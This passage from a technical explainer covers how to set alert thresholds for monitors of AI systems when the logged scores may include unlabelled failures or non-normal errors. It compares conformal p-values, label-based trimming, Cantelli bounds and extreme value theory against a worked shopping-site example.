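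If the log records the mode, the engineer can set a separate limit for each mode, as laboratories do for age groups. *Age-specific Reference Intervals of Abbott Intact PTH* (Kalaria, Lawson and colleagues, 2024) used refineR to estimate upper limits for parathyroid hormone, which rose from 8.6 picomoles per litre at ages 18–45 to 12.3 at ages 81–95. Of 55 patients diagnosed with a mild hormone disorder under the manufacturer's single limit of 7.2, only 22 exceeded the limit for their age.

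A mixture density network may be more suitable for a condition that changes continuously, such as system load. This neural network takes the condition as input and returns the share, mean and standard deviation of each group. Hepp, Zierk and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture density networks for the indirect estimation of reference intervals*, tested such networks on 400 simulated data sets with 5,000 or 10,000 results each. With random starting weights, the estimated healthy and pathological groups swapped places over part of the age range in 15 to 53 per cent of runs, making the limits there useless. Starting with one group above the other reduced this to at most 4 per cent with one training method and 8 to 19 per cent with another. Unlike kosmic and refineR, the version they tested assumes that pathological results are normally distributed at any given age.

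With too few records, even the right curve gives an unreliable limit. The limit of 16.1 from three bins has a standard error of about 0.6 with 1,000 records and roughly 2 with 100. The programs do better because they use the whole stretch, but refineR still issues a warning below 1,000 results, and reflimR requires at least 200 results after truncation.

Scores piled up at zero do not form a two-sided peak, and zero has no logarithm. In Eindhoven, staff left 79 per cent of the left-lung contours unchanged, so those would all score zero for the amount of correction. The engineer could fit a curve to the other 21 per cent. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.135 per cent, the engineer would then allow alerts on about 0.64 per cent of working records with a score above zero. However, if no failures scored zero, failures that made up 2 per cent of the whole log would make up almost 10 per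 cent of this part.

### What would have to hold for AI scores

An engineer who wants to use an indirect method should check several conditions:

- Most records are working records, and their scores form the largest peak.
- Part of that peak contains almost no failures.
- The chosen type of curve describes the working scores up to the threshold, including the part beyond the fitted stretch.
- The log covers one operating mode, or the engineer can separate the modes.
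- The scores are positive and do not pile up at a single value.
- The distribution of working scores stays the same throughout the log.
- The log contains thousands of largely independent records. Laboratories often keep one result per patient for this reason, whereas consecutive batches from an AI system may be very similar.

Many anomaly scores probably fail the condition about the curve. *K^4* (2025), a paper on anomalies in computer logs, notes that detectors based on probability density often produce scores resembling an exponential distribution. One-class classifiers, which learn a boundary around the training data, tend to produce scores with a sharp edge near zero and a long right tail. If the working scores were exponential, reflimR's rule would choose a log-normal curve, and a log-normal curve with the same quartiles puts the 99.865th percentile at more than three times its true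 value.

The closest work on AI scores estimates the share of failures rather than the limit. It includes *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022), whose estimator Lee and colleagues compared with their own method. The paper found that, on 22 data sets, anomaly detectors performed better when they flagged the share given by this estimator than with several alternative methods.

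## Which guarantees survive, and what does labelling a few records add?

A threshold based on ranks guarantees a limit on false alarms, even when the log contains unmarked failures, as long as those failures mostly score higher than working records. It does not guarantee a detection rate. In the running example, the threshold detects about 2 per cent of failures when it is set from the contaminated log, and about 95 per cent if staff first check the 50 highest-scoring records and remove the confirmed failures.

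### A guarantee from ranks

Conformal outlier detection does not fit a curve to the log. It ranks each new score among n past scores and computes a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alert if p is at most α. If four of 999 past batches scored at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

When all the past records are working records, a new working record raises an alert with probability at most α. If the n past scores and the new one all come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Its chance of being among the highest α(n + 1) scores is therefore at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution.

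The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the records carries no information. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) notes that data collected over time often violate this. If the score comes from a trained detector, the past scores must also come from records it was not trained on.

With n records in the log, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a strict threshold needs a long log. A false-alarm rate of 0.135 per cent requires at least 740 records, and with fewer the monitor would never raise an alert. Particle physicists claim a discovery only at a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) calculates that a single event could reach this only with about three million reference events. The software that Hennhöfer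 and colleagues describe can produce smaller p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the past scores, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

The guarantee is also an average over all the logs an engineer might have collected. With 1,000 clean records and α at 0.135 per cent, the threshold is the highest score in the log, and the average false-alarm rate is 1/1,001, or 0.1 per cent. But in some logs the highest score is low, which sets the threshold too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.135 per cent in 26 per cent of logs (0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰), and it exceeds 0.3 per cent in one log out of twenty. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports that a large fraction of users may have such a log, and proposes stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for most individual logs.

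An engineer may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the share of working records that raise one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of false alerts. It sorts the p-values of m new records from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of false alerts. It then raises alerts for the first k records. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried this on Shuttle, a standard benchmark of sensor readings, with 1,000 reference records and q at 20 per cent. They found that 18 per cent of the alerts were false and the detection rate was 99 per cent, but their reference records were all clean.

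### What failures in the log do to the guarantee

Suppose now that the log contains n₀ working records and n₁ unmarked failing ones. Let D be the average share of the logged failures that score above the threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound that can be written as

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (D − α) × n₁ / (n₀ + 1)

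The bound comes from counting the scores above the threshold. Of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, at most α(n + 1) can lie above it. Dn₁ of these belong to logged failures, and the rest belong to the n₀ + 1 working records. Each working record is equally likely to be the new one, so dividing α(n + 1) − Dn₁ by n₀ + 1 gives the bound.

If more than a share α of failures exceed the threshold, false alarms fall below the target. In the running example, they practically disappear. A conformal threshold is a percentile of the log with a small correction, so the earlier limit on detection, α/ε, also applies to it. A new failure raises an alert only if it scores higher than all 50 logged failures, which has a one in 51 chance of happening.

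The condition does not hold when failures score low. On the shopping site, a bug that counted every page visit twice would leave fewer customers with under three visits, which would lower the scores of the affected batches. In the worst case, no logged failure exceeds the threshold, so D is zero and the bound becomes roughly α/(1 − ε). With 5 per cent failures, this raises the permitted false-alarm rate only from 0.135 to 0.142 per cent. Someone who tampers with the log can do more damage, because the bound assumes that the log's working records are a fair sample.

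*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* simulates both kinds of contamination, with 20 per cent of the past records bad. The threshold applied to the size of a model's prediction errors, and the target was for 10 per cent of clean records to exceed it. When the bad records had unusually small errors, 12.9 per cent of clean records exceeded the threshold, close to the worst case of 12.5 per cent. When the bad records had wrong outcomes and therefore large errors, only 0.02 per cent of clean records exceeded it. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier analysed how contamination affects prediction intervals and proposed a correction for classification.

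### Dropping the highest scores without checking them

Bashari and colleagues also examine Naive-Trim, which drops the m highest scores and ranks new records among the rest, where m is a guess at the number of failures. Like iterative truncation, it removes some high-scoring working records, but here those records alone should determine the threshold.

In the running example, a correct guess of 50 does little harm. The top 50 records include about one working record, and the false-alarm rate rises to roughly 0.2 per cent. A guess of 100 also removes the 50 highest working scores, so the threshold becomes the 51st highest working score. The false-alarm rate is then 51/951, or 5.4 per cent, which is 40 times the target. Removing the same 100 records and setting the threshold three standard deviations above the mean gave a rate of only 0.5 per cent, because that threshold is higher than any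 remaining score.

Filtering the log by something other than the score avoids this bias. According to *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, a filter helps if it removes a much larger share of the bad records than of the clean ones, and if it removes clean records independently of their scores. In the simulation with small errors, where the bad records had very unusual inputs, a filter on the inputs reduced the share of clean records above the threshold from 12.9 to 10.5 per cent.

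Three other input filters made almost no difference on real US census data, where the clean records came from California and the contamination from Texas, New York and Florida. Each filter kept about 95 per cent of both groups, so the proportion of contamination barely changed.

Even a good filter may not be enough for a strict threshold. Suppose the shopping site used its maintenance records to drop 90 per cent of the failing batches and only 5 per cent of the working ones. Failures would still make up 0.55 per cent of the remaining log. With a target of 0.135 per cent, the monitor could detect at most a quarter of failures like those that remained.

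### Having people check the highest scores

Label-Trim, the method that Bashari and colleagues propose, spends a limited number of labels on the suspicious end of the log:

1. Sort the past records by score.
2. Have people find out whether each of the m highest-scoring records was a failure.
3. Remove the confirmed failures and keep everything else, including the high-scoring records that turned out to be working.
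4. Rank new scores among the records that remain.

In the running example, staff who labelled 50 records would find about 49 failures. The threshold would then usually be the highest working score, which would average about 16.5 and give a false-alarm rate of around 0.1 per cent.

Using the same 50 labels on randomly chosen records would confirm 47 or 48 of them as working. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 2 per cent, so a monitor that used only those records could not meet the target. It would need around 780 random labels to find 740 working records.

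The number of labels needed depends on how many failures the log contains. With m labels, staff can remove at most m failures, and at most a share α of the remaining records can then lie above the threshold. The detection rate for failures like those in the log is therefore at most about (m + αn)/n₁. If the log had 10,000 records and the same failure share, at least 450 failures would remain after 50 labels, which would limit the detection rate to 13 per cent. An engineer with few labels should therefore clean a shorter log, as long as it has enough records for the target.

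Bashari and colleagues prove that Label-Trim approximately keeps the false-alarm guarantee if m is at most α(n + 1). This condition is severe for strict thresholds. With a target of 0.135 per cent and 1,000 records, it allows one label, and 50 labels would require a log of about 37,000 records. When the condition holds, labelling can at most double the limit on detection, from α/ε to 2α/ε. For the 0.135 per cent target, the doubled limit is 5.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the records are failures. The theorem also adds 1/(n₀ + 1) to the permitted false-alarm rate. With 950 working records, this addition nearly doubles the permitted rate for a target of 0.135 per cent but hardly matters for a target of 2 per cent.

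The theorem therefore does not cover the useful case in the running example, though it is still reasonable to expect few false alarms there. If the labelled records reliably include every failure, the remaining log contains no failures and the ordinary guarantee applies.

### How the methods did in experiments

Bashari and colleagues tested the methods on nine data sets, with 100 random splits of each. Three are tabular: Shuttle, credit-card fraud and KDDCup99 (network intrusions). In the other six, the working records are everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and the failures are images from elsewhere. The logs held 2,500 records for the tabular sets and 3,000 for the image sets. Failures made up the same share of the detector's training data as of the logs.

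The table shows the results for one image set, where the failures are photographs of house numbers. The target false-alarm rate was 2 per cent.

| Treatment of the log | False alarms, 1% failures | Detection, 1% failures | False alarms, 5% failures | Detection, 5% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 43% | 0.7% | 25% |
| All failures removed (ideal) | 2.1% | 47% | 2.0% | 46% |
| Naive-Trim | 2.6% | 51% | 4.1% | 61% |
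| Only 50 random records, labelled | 2.0% | 36% | 0.8% | 13% |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 2.0% | 46% | 1.3% | 37% |

With the untreated log, the experiments gave false-alarm rates of 1.6 and 0.7 per cent, close to the 1.6 and 0.8 per cent that the bound allows given the measured detection rates for D. When all failures were removed, detection hardly changed as the share of failures in the training data rose, so the drop in detection from 43 to 25 per cent comes almost entirely from the threshold. The image detector used a pretrained network, and the contaminated training data only set a cut-off inside it.

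Naive-Trim detected the most failures, but only by raising false alarms at twice the intended rate. It did so even though it removed exactly as many records as there were failures, a number an engineer would not normally know. With 5 per cent failures, the doubled rate implies that at least 60 of the 150 removed records were not failures.

Label-Trim matched the ideal log almost exactly when 1 per cent of the records were failures. At 5 per cent, it closed a little over half of the gap between the untreated log and the ideal log, because at least 100 of the 150 failures stayed in the log. The averages over all six image sets are similar. At 5 per cent failures, Label-Trim had a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent and detected 38 per cent more failures than a threshold set from the untreated log, while a threshold set from the ideal log detected 67 per cent more.

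Labelling helped more when the false-alarm target was stricter, at 1 per cent. When 5 per cent of the log was failures, Label-Trim detected 79 per cent more failures than the untreated log did, and the ideal log detected 96 per cent more. Label-Trim's false alarms averaged 0.8 per cent, even though it used 50 labels, more than the theorem allows. The 50 random labels were useless at this target because their smallest p-value was above 1 per cent.

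On Shuttle, with 3 per cent failures and a target of 2 per cent, labelling 40 to 50 records brought detection almost to the level of a clean log. The contaminated log contained 75 failures, so at least 25 remained after 50 labels, but a 2 per cent target allows about 49 records above the threshold. As the failure share rose, the detector became worse at telling failures from normal records, and labelling 50 records caught fewer of the failures.

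These results are encouraging for Label-Trim, but the experiments don't fully match conditions at the shopping site. The strictest target in the image experiments is seven times as loose as 0.135 per cent. The labels came with the data sets, so staff never had to wait weeks for an outcome or guess it. If staff wrongly confirm a working record as a failure, they remove it from the top of the log, just as Naive-Trim would.

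### Adding a small set of confirmed working records

Some organisations already have a few confirmed working records, for instance from an earlier investigation. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, combine such a set with a large contaminated log from which a program has removed the highest scores. Their method raises an alert in either of two cases:

- The p-value from the clean set alone is at most α.
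- The p-value from both sets together is at most α, and the p-value from the clean set is at most α + δ, where δ is an extra allowance that the engineer chooses.

Every alert therefore requires a p-value of at most α + δ from the clean set, so the false-alarm rate is at most α + δ however many failures the log contains. If the log is good, the rate should stay close to α.

Tests of the method on the same three tabular data sets used a target of 15 per cent for the chance of at least one false alarm in a group of records, with an allowance of 10 percentage points. The measured rates were close to the target. On Shuttle, the method detected more failures than using the clean set alone, and almost as many as using a fully labelled log. A strict target still requires a fairly large clean set. With α and δ both at 0.135 per cent, the clean set needs at least 370 records, half as many as it would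 need if used alone.

### The same result in particle physics

Physicists who search for new particles face a similar problem. They compare collision events with reference events that should contain only known physics, but some events from the new particle may leak into the reference. Araz and Spannowsky argue that this is usually safe. If the leaked events tend to score higher than ordinary ones, contamination is like replacing some reference scores with higher ones. This can only increase the number of reference scores above a new event's score, so the event's p-value can only rise and false alarms can only become rarer.

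The theorem comes from earlier work, so the new evidence is the simulation. With 5 per cent contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the actual rate was about 0.9 per cent. The mixture formula implies that roughly 83 per cent of the leaked events still scored above the threshold. Detection fell much less than in the running example because the target was as large as the contamination.

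Araz and Spannowsky warn that the argument can fail if the data used to train the score are also contaminated. Failures may then score low, for example because an autoencoder has learned to reconstruct them. In the experiments by Bashari and colleagues, the training data were contaminated on all nine data sets, and using the untreated logs still gave fewer false alarms than intended. This is reassuring for moderate failure shares and detectors like theirs, but it does not cover a detector that reproduces failures almost perfectly.

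A mismatch between past and new working records did more harm than contamination could have. On simulated collisions from a public data set, Araz and Spannowsky took reference events from neighbouring mass ranges, where ordinary events score slightly differently. The false-alarm rate was 8.7 per cent instead of 5, whether they used 100 reference events or 380,000. Giving more weight to reference events that resembled the new ones brought the rate back to 5.0 per cent, but roughly doubled the typical p-value of genuine signals. Contamination of 5 per cent could have raised the rate to at most 5.3 per cent.

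## What if the errors of a working system are not normally distributed?

If the errors are not normally distributed, a limit three standard deviations above the mean can raise more than 20 times as many false alarms as intended, or hardly any. A limit based on the median and the MAD, which failures in the log distort least, usually raises even more false alarms when the working scores have a long upper tail. Other methods can set a better threshold if the log contains no failures. If it may contain some, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the highest ones come from failures or from a working system that occasionally makes large errors.

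### What the scores look like

Many scores cannot follow a normal distribution because of how the monitor computes them. Even if a model's errors are normally distributed, their absolute values are never negative and have a longer tail on the right. Squaring the errors makes that tail longer. Percentages and similarity scores have an upper bound, and corrections to a good AI system's output cluster at zero. A system that serves both daytime and overnight customers may produce scores with two peaks.

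The table gives the false-alarm rates for a very long log without failures. Both limits would have a rate of 0.135 per cent if the scores were normal. The last column shows how far above the mean the threshold must be to achieve that rate.

| Working scores | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 scaled MADs | Standard deviations needed for 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.135% | 0.135% | 3.0 |
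| Spread evenly between two bounds | 0% | 0% | 1.7 |
| Absolute size of a normal error | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.0 |
| Square of a normal error | 2.2% | 13% | 6.6 |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 5.9% | 5.6 |
| Log-normal (the logarithm has standard deviation 0.5) | 1.5% | 3.6% | 5.5 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom | 0.7% | 2.1% | 5.3 |
| 79% zeros, the rest exponential | 2.7% | 21% | 7.9 |
| Two normal modes, 5% of records in the higher one | 3.1% | 4.8% | 4.5 |
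| Two normal modes, 20% of records in the higher one | 0.07% | 14% | 2.9 |

(The two modes are centred on 10 and 20 with a standard deviation of 2, like the two groups in the running example, but here both are healthy.)

Records rank in the same order by absolute error as by squared error, but the false-alarm rate of the Gaussian limit more than doubles when the engineer squares the errors. A threshold set at a percentile of the scores from the working system would flag the same records with either measure.

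*Empirical Non-Parametric Control Charts* (2007) explains that control charts are very sensitive to non-normality because their limits lie far out in the tails of the distribution. A normality test, such as the one the Eindhoven hospital used, offers little protection because only one or two of 1,000 normally distributed scores would lie beyond the limit.

No single correction works for every shape of distribution. *Phasing out Monte Carlo* (Osan, 2026) studies rules that accept or reject a batch of products from the mean and standard deviation of 10 to 30 units. For moderately skewed or heavy-tailed measurements, calculations that assumed a normal distribution gave acceptance probabilities that were off by 0.1 to 0.13. Under the same rule, these estimates were too high for some batches and too low for others, so adding a constant would not correct them.

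### Why the robust limit raises more false alarms

Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when its "degrees of freedom" are few. Suppose the working scores on the shopping site follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The share of scores above 10 + 2x is then

(1/π) × [arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²)]

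The Gaussian limit is 16, as before, so x is 3 and the false-alarm rate is (0.3218 − 0.3)/π = 0.69 per cent. The scaled MAD is 1.31, so the robust limit is 10 + 3 × 1.31 = 13.9. At that limit, x is 1.96 and the false-alarm rate is 2.1 per cent. With a thousand working batches a day, the Gaussian limit gives about seven false alarms and the robust limit 21, whereas the engineer intended one or two.

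The MAD is not affected by extreme errors, which helps when they come from failures. Here, though, they come from healthy records, and the standard deviation at least reflects them.

The threshold that meets the 0.135 per cent target is 20.6. It would detect only 37 per cent of failures centred on 20, compared with 98 per cent for the limit of 16. Heavy tails therefore make failures harder to detect even when the engineer knows the exact distribution.

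Failures in the log can hide the excess false alarms. If 5 per cent of the records are failures with scores centred on 20, the Gaussian limit rises to 19.4, as it did with normally distributed scores. The false-alarm rate for the heavy-tailed working records is then 0.2 per cent, close to the target. If the engineer removed all the failures and nothing else, then estimated the limit again, false alarms would more than triple.

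One remedy is to average many records and monitor the averages, which are closer to normal than the individual scores. Huberts (2018) considers this for organisations with large data sets. The improvement can be slow: for exponential scores, averaging 25 records lowers the false-alarm rate of the three-standard-deviation limit from 1.8 to 0.45 per cent, and averaging 100 lowers it to 0.28 per cent, still twice the target. Averaging also delays alerts and makes failures that affect single records harder to detect.

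A cumulative sum chart also combines several measurements. Tran (2026) reports in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* that one such chart for the ratio of two measurements was insensitive to symmetric heavy tails but raised false alarms slightly too early when the data were contaminated.

### Percentiles and bounds for any shape

Transforming the scores, with Box–Cox for example, helps only if the result is normal far into the tail. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the logged scores requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but a very high percentile requires a very long log. If k records from the working system lie above the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate typically differs from the intended rate by a fraction of about 1/√k, whatever the distribution. An engineer who wants a rate of 0.135 per cent,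 accurate to within a tenth of that value, therefore needs about 100 records above the threshold, which takes about 74,000 records from the working system.

Mathematical bounds avoid assumptions about the shape in another way. Chebyshev's inequality says that at most 1/c² of any distribution lies c or more standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides. Cantelli's inequality covers the upper side alone:

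share at or above μ + cσ ≤ 1/(1 + c²)

For any u ≥ 0, if a score Y is at least μ + cσ, then (Y − μ + u)² is at least (cσ + u)². The average of (Y − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the share of scores at or above μ + cσ is at most (σ² + u²)/(cσ + u)². Choosing u = σ/c gives the bound, 1/(1 + c²).

For c = 3 the bound is one tenth. When extreme failures make up more than a tenth of the log, the Gaussian limit can fail to flag any of them. The bound also means that the Gaussian limit's false-alarm rate on a clean log cannot exceed 10 per cent, whatever the distribution of the scores. A limit set from the median and MAD has no such guarantee.

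To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold has to be

μ + σ√(1/α − 1)

For 0.135 per cent, this threshold is 27.2 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example that is a score of 64.4, which is too high to detect failures that score around 20. The threshold is so high because the bound has to cover the worst possible distribution, in which all the scores above the mean equal the threshold, and real scores are rarely distributed this way.

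Iannaccio and Vichi's *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers* (2026) applies Cantelli's bound to data that may contain outliers. It scores each record by summing the squared distances to some of its neighbours, skipping the nearest ones so that outliers in a small, tight cluster still score high. For each m, a program computes the Cantelli threshold from the m lowest scores. It keeps the lowest threshold that separates those m records from the rest.

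The result depends heavily on the chosen α. In the running example with 5 per cent failures, an α of 10 per cent gives a multiplier of 3 and a final threshold of 15.9, which detects 98 per cent of failures with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.15 per cent. At an α of 5 per cent, the default in their clustering method, the multiplier is 4.36. Each candidate threshold then has some failures below it, which widen the spread and raise the next candidate, until the threshold reaches 22.9 and detects 8 per cent of failures. The inequality is correct, but it requires the mean and standard deviation of the working scores, which the engineer does not know.

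### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often a value will exceed a level it has rarely or never reached. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Dutch engineers then had to decide how high to build dikes against waves nobody had observed.

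The method used for thresholds is called peaks over threshold. The engineer picks a fairly high level u, such as the 98th percentile, and looks only at the scores above it, the peaks. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for most common distributions, the amount y by which a peak exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough:

share of peaks with an excess above y = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

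The scale β describes the typical size of the excesses. The shape ξ describes how the tail ends:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of the score. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/3.
- If ξ is 0, the tail falls exponentially. The tails of normal and exponential distributions both approach this case.
- If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u − β/ξ. For scores spread evenly between two bounds, ξ is −1.

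Süveges (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, notes that the mean of the score's rth power exists only if rξ is below 1. If ξ is one half or more, the standard deviation is infinite, so a Gaussian alert threshold computed from the log does not converge as the log grows.

Let n be the number of records and N the number of peaks. The share of all records above a score t is N/n times the share of peaks that exceed t. Setting this equal to the target α and solving for t gives the threshold:

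t = u + (β/ξ) × [(αn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

In the heavy-tailed example, the 98th percentile is 14.0. A curve with ξ = 1/3 that matches the density there has a scale of 1.6, so the threshold is 14.0 + 4.8 × [(0.00135/0.02)^(−1/3) − 1] = 21.0, close to the correct 20.6.

The engineer has to estimate ξ and β, and a log of 1,000 records provides only 20 peaks. *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, 2010) gives a formula for the variances of the usual maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed peaks most probable. By this formula, 20 peaks would give a standard error of 0.3 for ξ and about 2.6 points for the threshold. With 10,000 records, the threshold's standard error falls to 0.8. Even with 1,000 records, the fitted threshold is clearly more precise than the percentile, which at that size is the highest score in the log. In nine logs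 out of ten, the highest score would lie between 18 and 42, compared with roughly 17 to 25 for the fitted threshold.

Raising u makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer peaks. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes the choice of u as a trade-off between variance and the bias from including records outside the tail.

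### SPOT and its use in monitoring

Siffer and colleagues introduced the method to anomaly detection on data streams with an algorithm called SPOT. It fits the tail to an initial batch of about 1,000 unlabelled records and then handles each new score in one of three ways:

1. If the score exceeds the alert threshold, SPOT raises an alert and leaves the score out of later fits.
2. If it lies between u and the alert threshold, SPOT adds it to the peaks and computes a new threshold.
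3. If it lies below u, SPOT only increases the count of records.

On simulated normal data with a target of 0.1 per cent, the thresholds moved closer to the correct value as more records arrived. Siffer and colleagues also tested SPOT on internet traffic from 2012, scoring each 50-millisecond window by its share of packets that request a new connection. They set the initial threshold from one day's data and searched for attacks in the next. With a target of 0.01 per cent, SPOT detected 86 per cent of the malicious traffic flows, with a false-alarm rate just under 4 per cent. The test shows that the alerts were useful, but it doesn't show that SPOT met its target, because the target applies to windows and can't be compared with a false-alarm rate measured on all the flows inside flagged windows.

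Later applications leave the same doubt about strict targets. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2 per cent of scores, requires at least 30 peaks and aims for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the minimum of 30 peaks, there would be about 1,500 records, some 15 of them above the final threshold, so an ordinary percentile would give a similar result. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the fitted tail could in principle reach rates below 1/n, where n is the number of records, and that a percentile has no data there. However, it tests only rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent, which are outside that range.

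Treating records that depend on each other as independent makes the fit look more precise than it is. *DANTE* fitted the tail of a score that measures how similar the signals at two gravitational-wave observatories are. The estimated shape parameter was −0.48, which implies that the score cannot exceed 0.988. Its standard error of 0.004 was calculated as if the 36,941 peaks were independent, but the comparison had used each stretch of data many times, so the effective sample size was about 608.

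Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) conclude in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that such a threshold is a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee. They ask engineers to test it on separate data and to allow for dependence, uncertain parameters and changes after deployment.

### What failures do to the fitted tail

Extreme value theory uses the highest scores in the log, where failures are most common. When 5 per cent of the records in the running example are failures, the 98th percentile of the log is 20.5, and nearly every peak above it is a failure. The fitted curve then describes the failures' scores and puts the threshold at about 23.9, the same threshold as taking the percentile directly from the log. A better fit would not remove the limit of α/ε on the detection rate, because the method would still estimate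 a percentile of the whole log.

A few very extreme failures cause a different problem by raising the estimated shape, which makes the tail look much heavier. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko replaced 15 of 1,000 large Danish fire insurance claims with absurdly large values. The confidence interval for the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape then extended beyond the range of their plot, but several robust estimates stayed reliable.

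They also simulated samples of 40 peaks with a true shape of 0.7, in which about 8 per cent of values were extreme errors. The table shows the combined mean squared error of the estimated shape and scale, multiplied by the sample size.

| Method | Clean peaks | Contaminated peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.7 | 15 million |
| Maximum likelihood without the highest values | 31.6 | 252,000 |
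| Robust estimate (RMXE) | 9.3 | 19.8 |

The second method drops about four of the 40 peaks without correcting for their removal. On clean data this makes the tail look too light, just as truncation makes the standard deviation too small. The method also failed on contaminated samples, probably because some of them contained more errors than it removed.

RMXE limits the influence of each value and guards against an unknown share of errors. It tolerates bad values in roughly a third of its data, but it uses only the peaks. If the peaks are the top 2 per cent of the log, a third of them is about 0.7 per cent of all records. In the running example, if 1 per cent of all records are failures, they make up about half of the peaks. Using the top 20 per cent of the log as peaks would reduce that share to a twentieth, but the curve would then also have to fit many ordinary scores, and the theorem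 does not justify using it for those.

### A heavy tail or a few failures?

As with the overnight customers on the shopping site, a log can have two different explanations, even when its scores form a single peak. Suppose the scores in a very long log follow the t distribution from the earlier example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. One explanation is that the system never failed and its working scores have a heavy tail.

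A second explanation is that 1.1 per cent of the records are failures, all with scores above 12. Up to 12, the working scores have the same density as the whole log. Above 12, their density falls exponentially, by a factor of e for each point. The density of the whole log falls at the same proportional rate at 12 but more slowly at higher scores, so it stays above the exponential curve. The failures fill the gap between the two curves, so adding them to the working records reproduces the log exactly.

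| | No failures, heavy tail | 1.1% failures, lighter tail |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 0.135% false alarms | 20.6 | 16.1 |
| False-alarm rate with a threshold of 16.1 | 0.67% | 0.135% |
| Detection rate with a threshold of 16.1 | no failures to detect | 47% |
| False-alarm rate with a threshold of 20.6 | 0.135% | 0.001% |
| Detection rate with a threshold of 20.6 | no failures to detect | 12% |

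An engineer who mistakes the heavy-tailed errors of a working system for failures gets five times the intended number of false alarms. The opposite mistake raises the share of failures missed from 53 to 88 per cent.

The same log has many other explanations, because any fraction of the records at each score, from none to all, could be failures. Robust methods rely on assumptions to choose among them. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko, for instance, assume that the good peaks follow a generalised Pareto distribution, let the bad ones have any distribution, and acknowledge that the share of bad ones is rarely known.

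Some methods assume a light tail. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) treats the lowest-scoring half of the records as typical, then examines the rest in ascending order. It flags the first record whose score is too high for the fitted curve, along with every record above it. The underlying theorem covers tails like those of the normal and exponential distributions, but not the heavy tail of the t distribution. On a heavy-tailed log, the method could therefore report healthy records as anomalies.

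Information other than the scores can show which explanation is right, and a few labels may be enough. A log of 1,000 records would contain six or seven scores above 16.1, of which 80 per cent would be failures under the second explanation and none under the first. If staff checked three of these records at random and all three were working records, the second explanation would be very unlikely, since the probability of that result under it is 0.8 per cent. Confirmed working records also help, but the engineer needs many more of them, because out of 1,000, only about seven should score above 16.1 if the tail is heavy, and one or two if it is not.

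Even without labels, an engineer may know that a working system errs equally often in both directions and that failures only raise the score. The engineer can then use the lower half of the log to see how heavy the tail of the working scores is. In this example, 0.69 per cent of scores lie below 4 and the same share lie above 16, which supports the first explanation. This test does not work for squared errors or other scores that measure only the size of an error.

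The timing of high scores gives weaker evidence. High scores from independent random errors should be scattered through the log, while a run of them suggests a common cause, which may be a broken database or a marketing campaign. Spotorno and colleagues note that in machines, likewise, a sensor fault, an outside disturbance or an inaccurate model can all produce the same error. They propose that monitoring should also account for how long the error lasts and how uncertain the system's estimate of its operating mode is.

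## Which new records should be allowed to move the threshold?

If possible, only records known to be successes should move the threshold, because new failures raise it just as old ones do. In a test on simulated robots with a target of 10 per cent false alarms, a threshold that moved after every record detected 29 per cent of failures, while one that moved only after successes detected 94 per cent. This policy requires every record to be labelled promptly and correctly as a success or failure, and many organisations lack such labels. They can instead leave out the records that raised an alert, but this can cause long runs of false alarms.

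### The update rule

*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) concludes that a fixed threshold set from training data can keep working in a stable system, but drift can quickly make it far too strict or far too loose.

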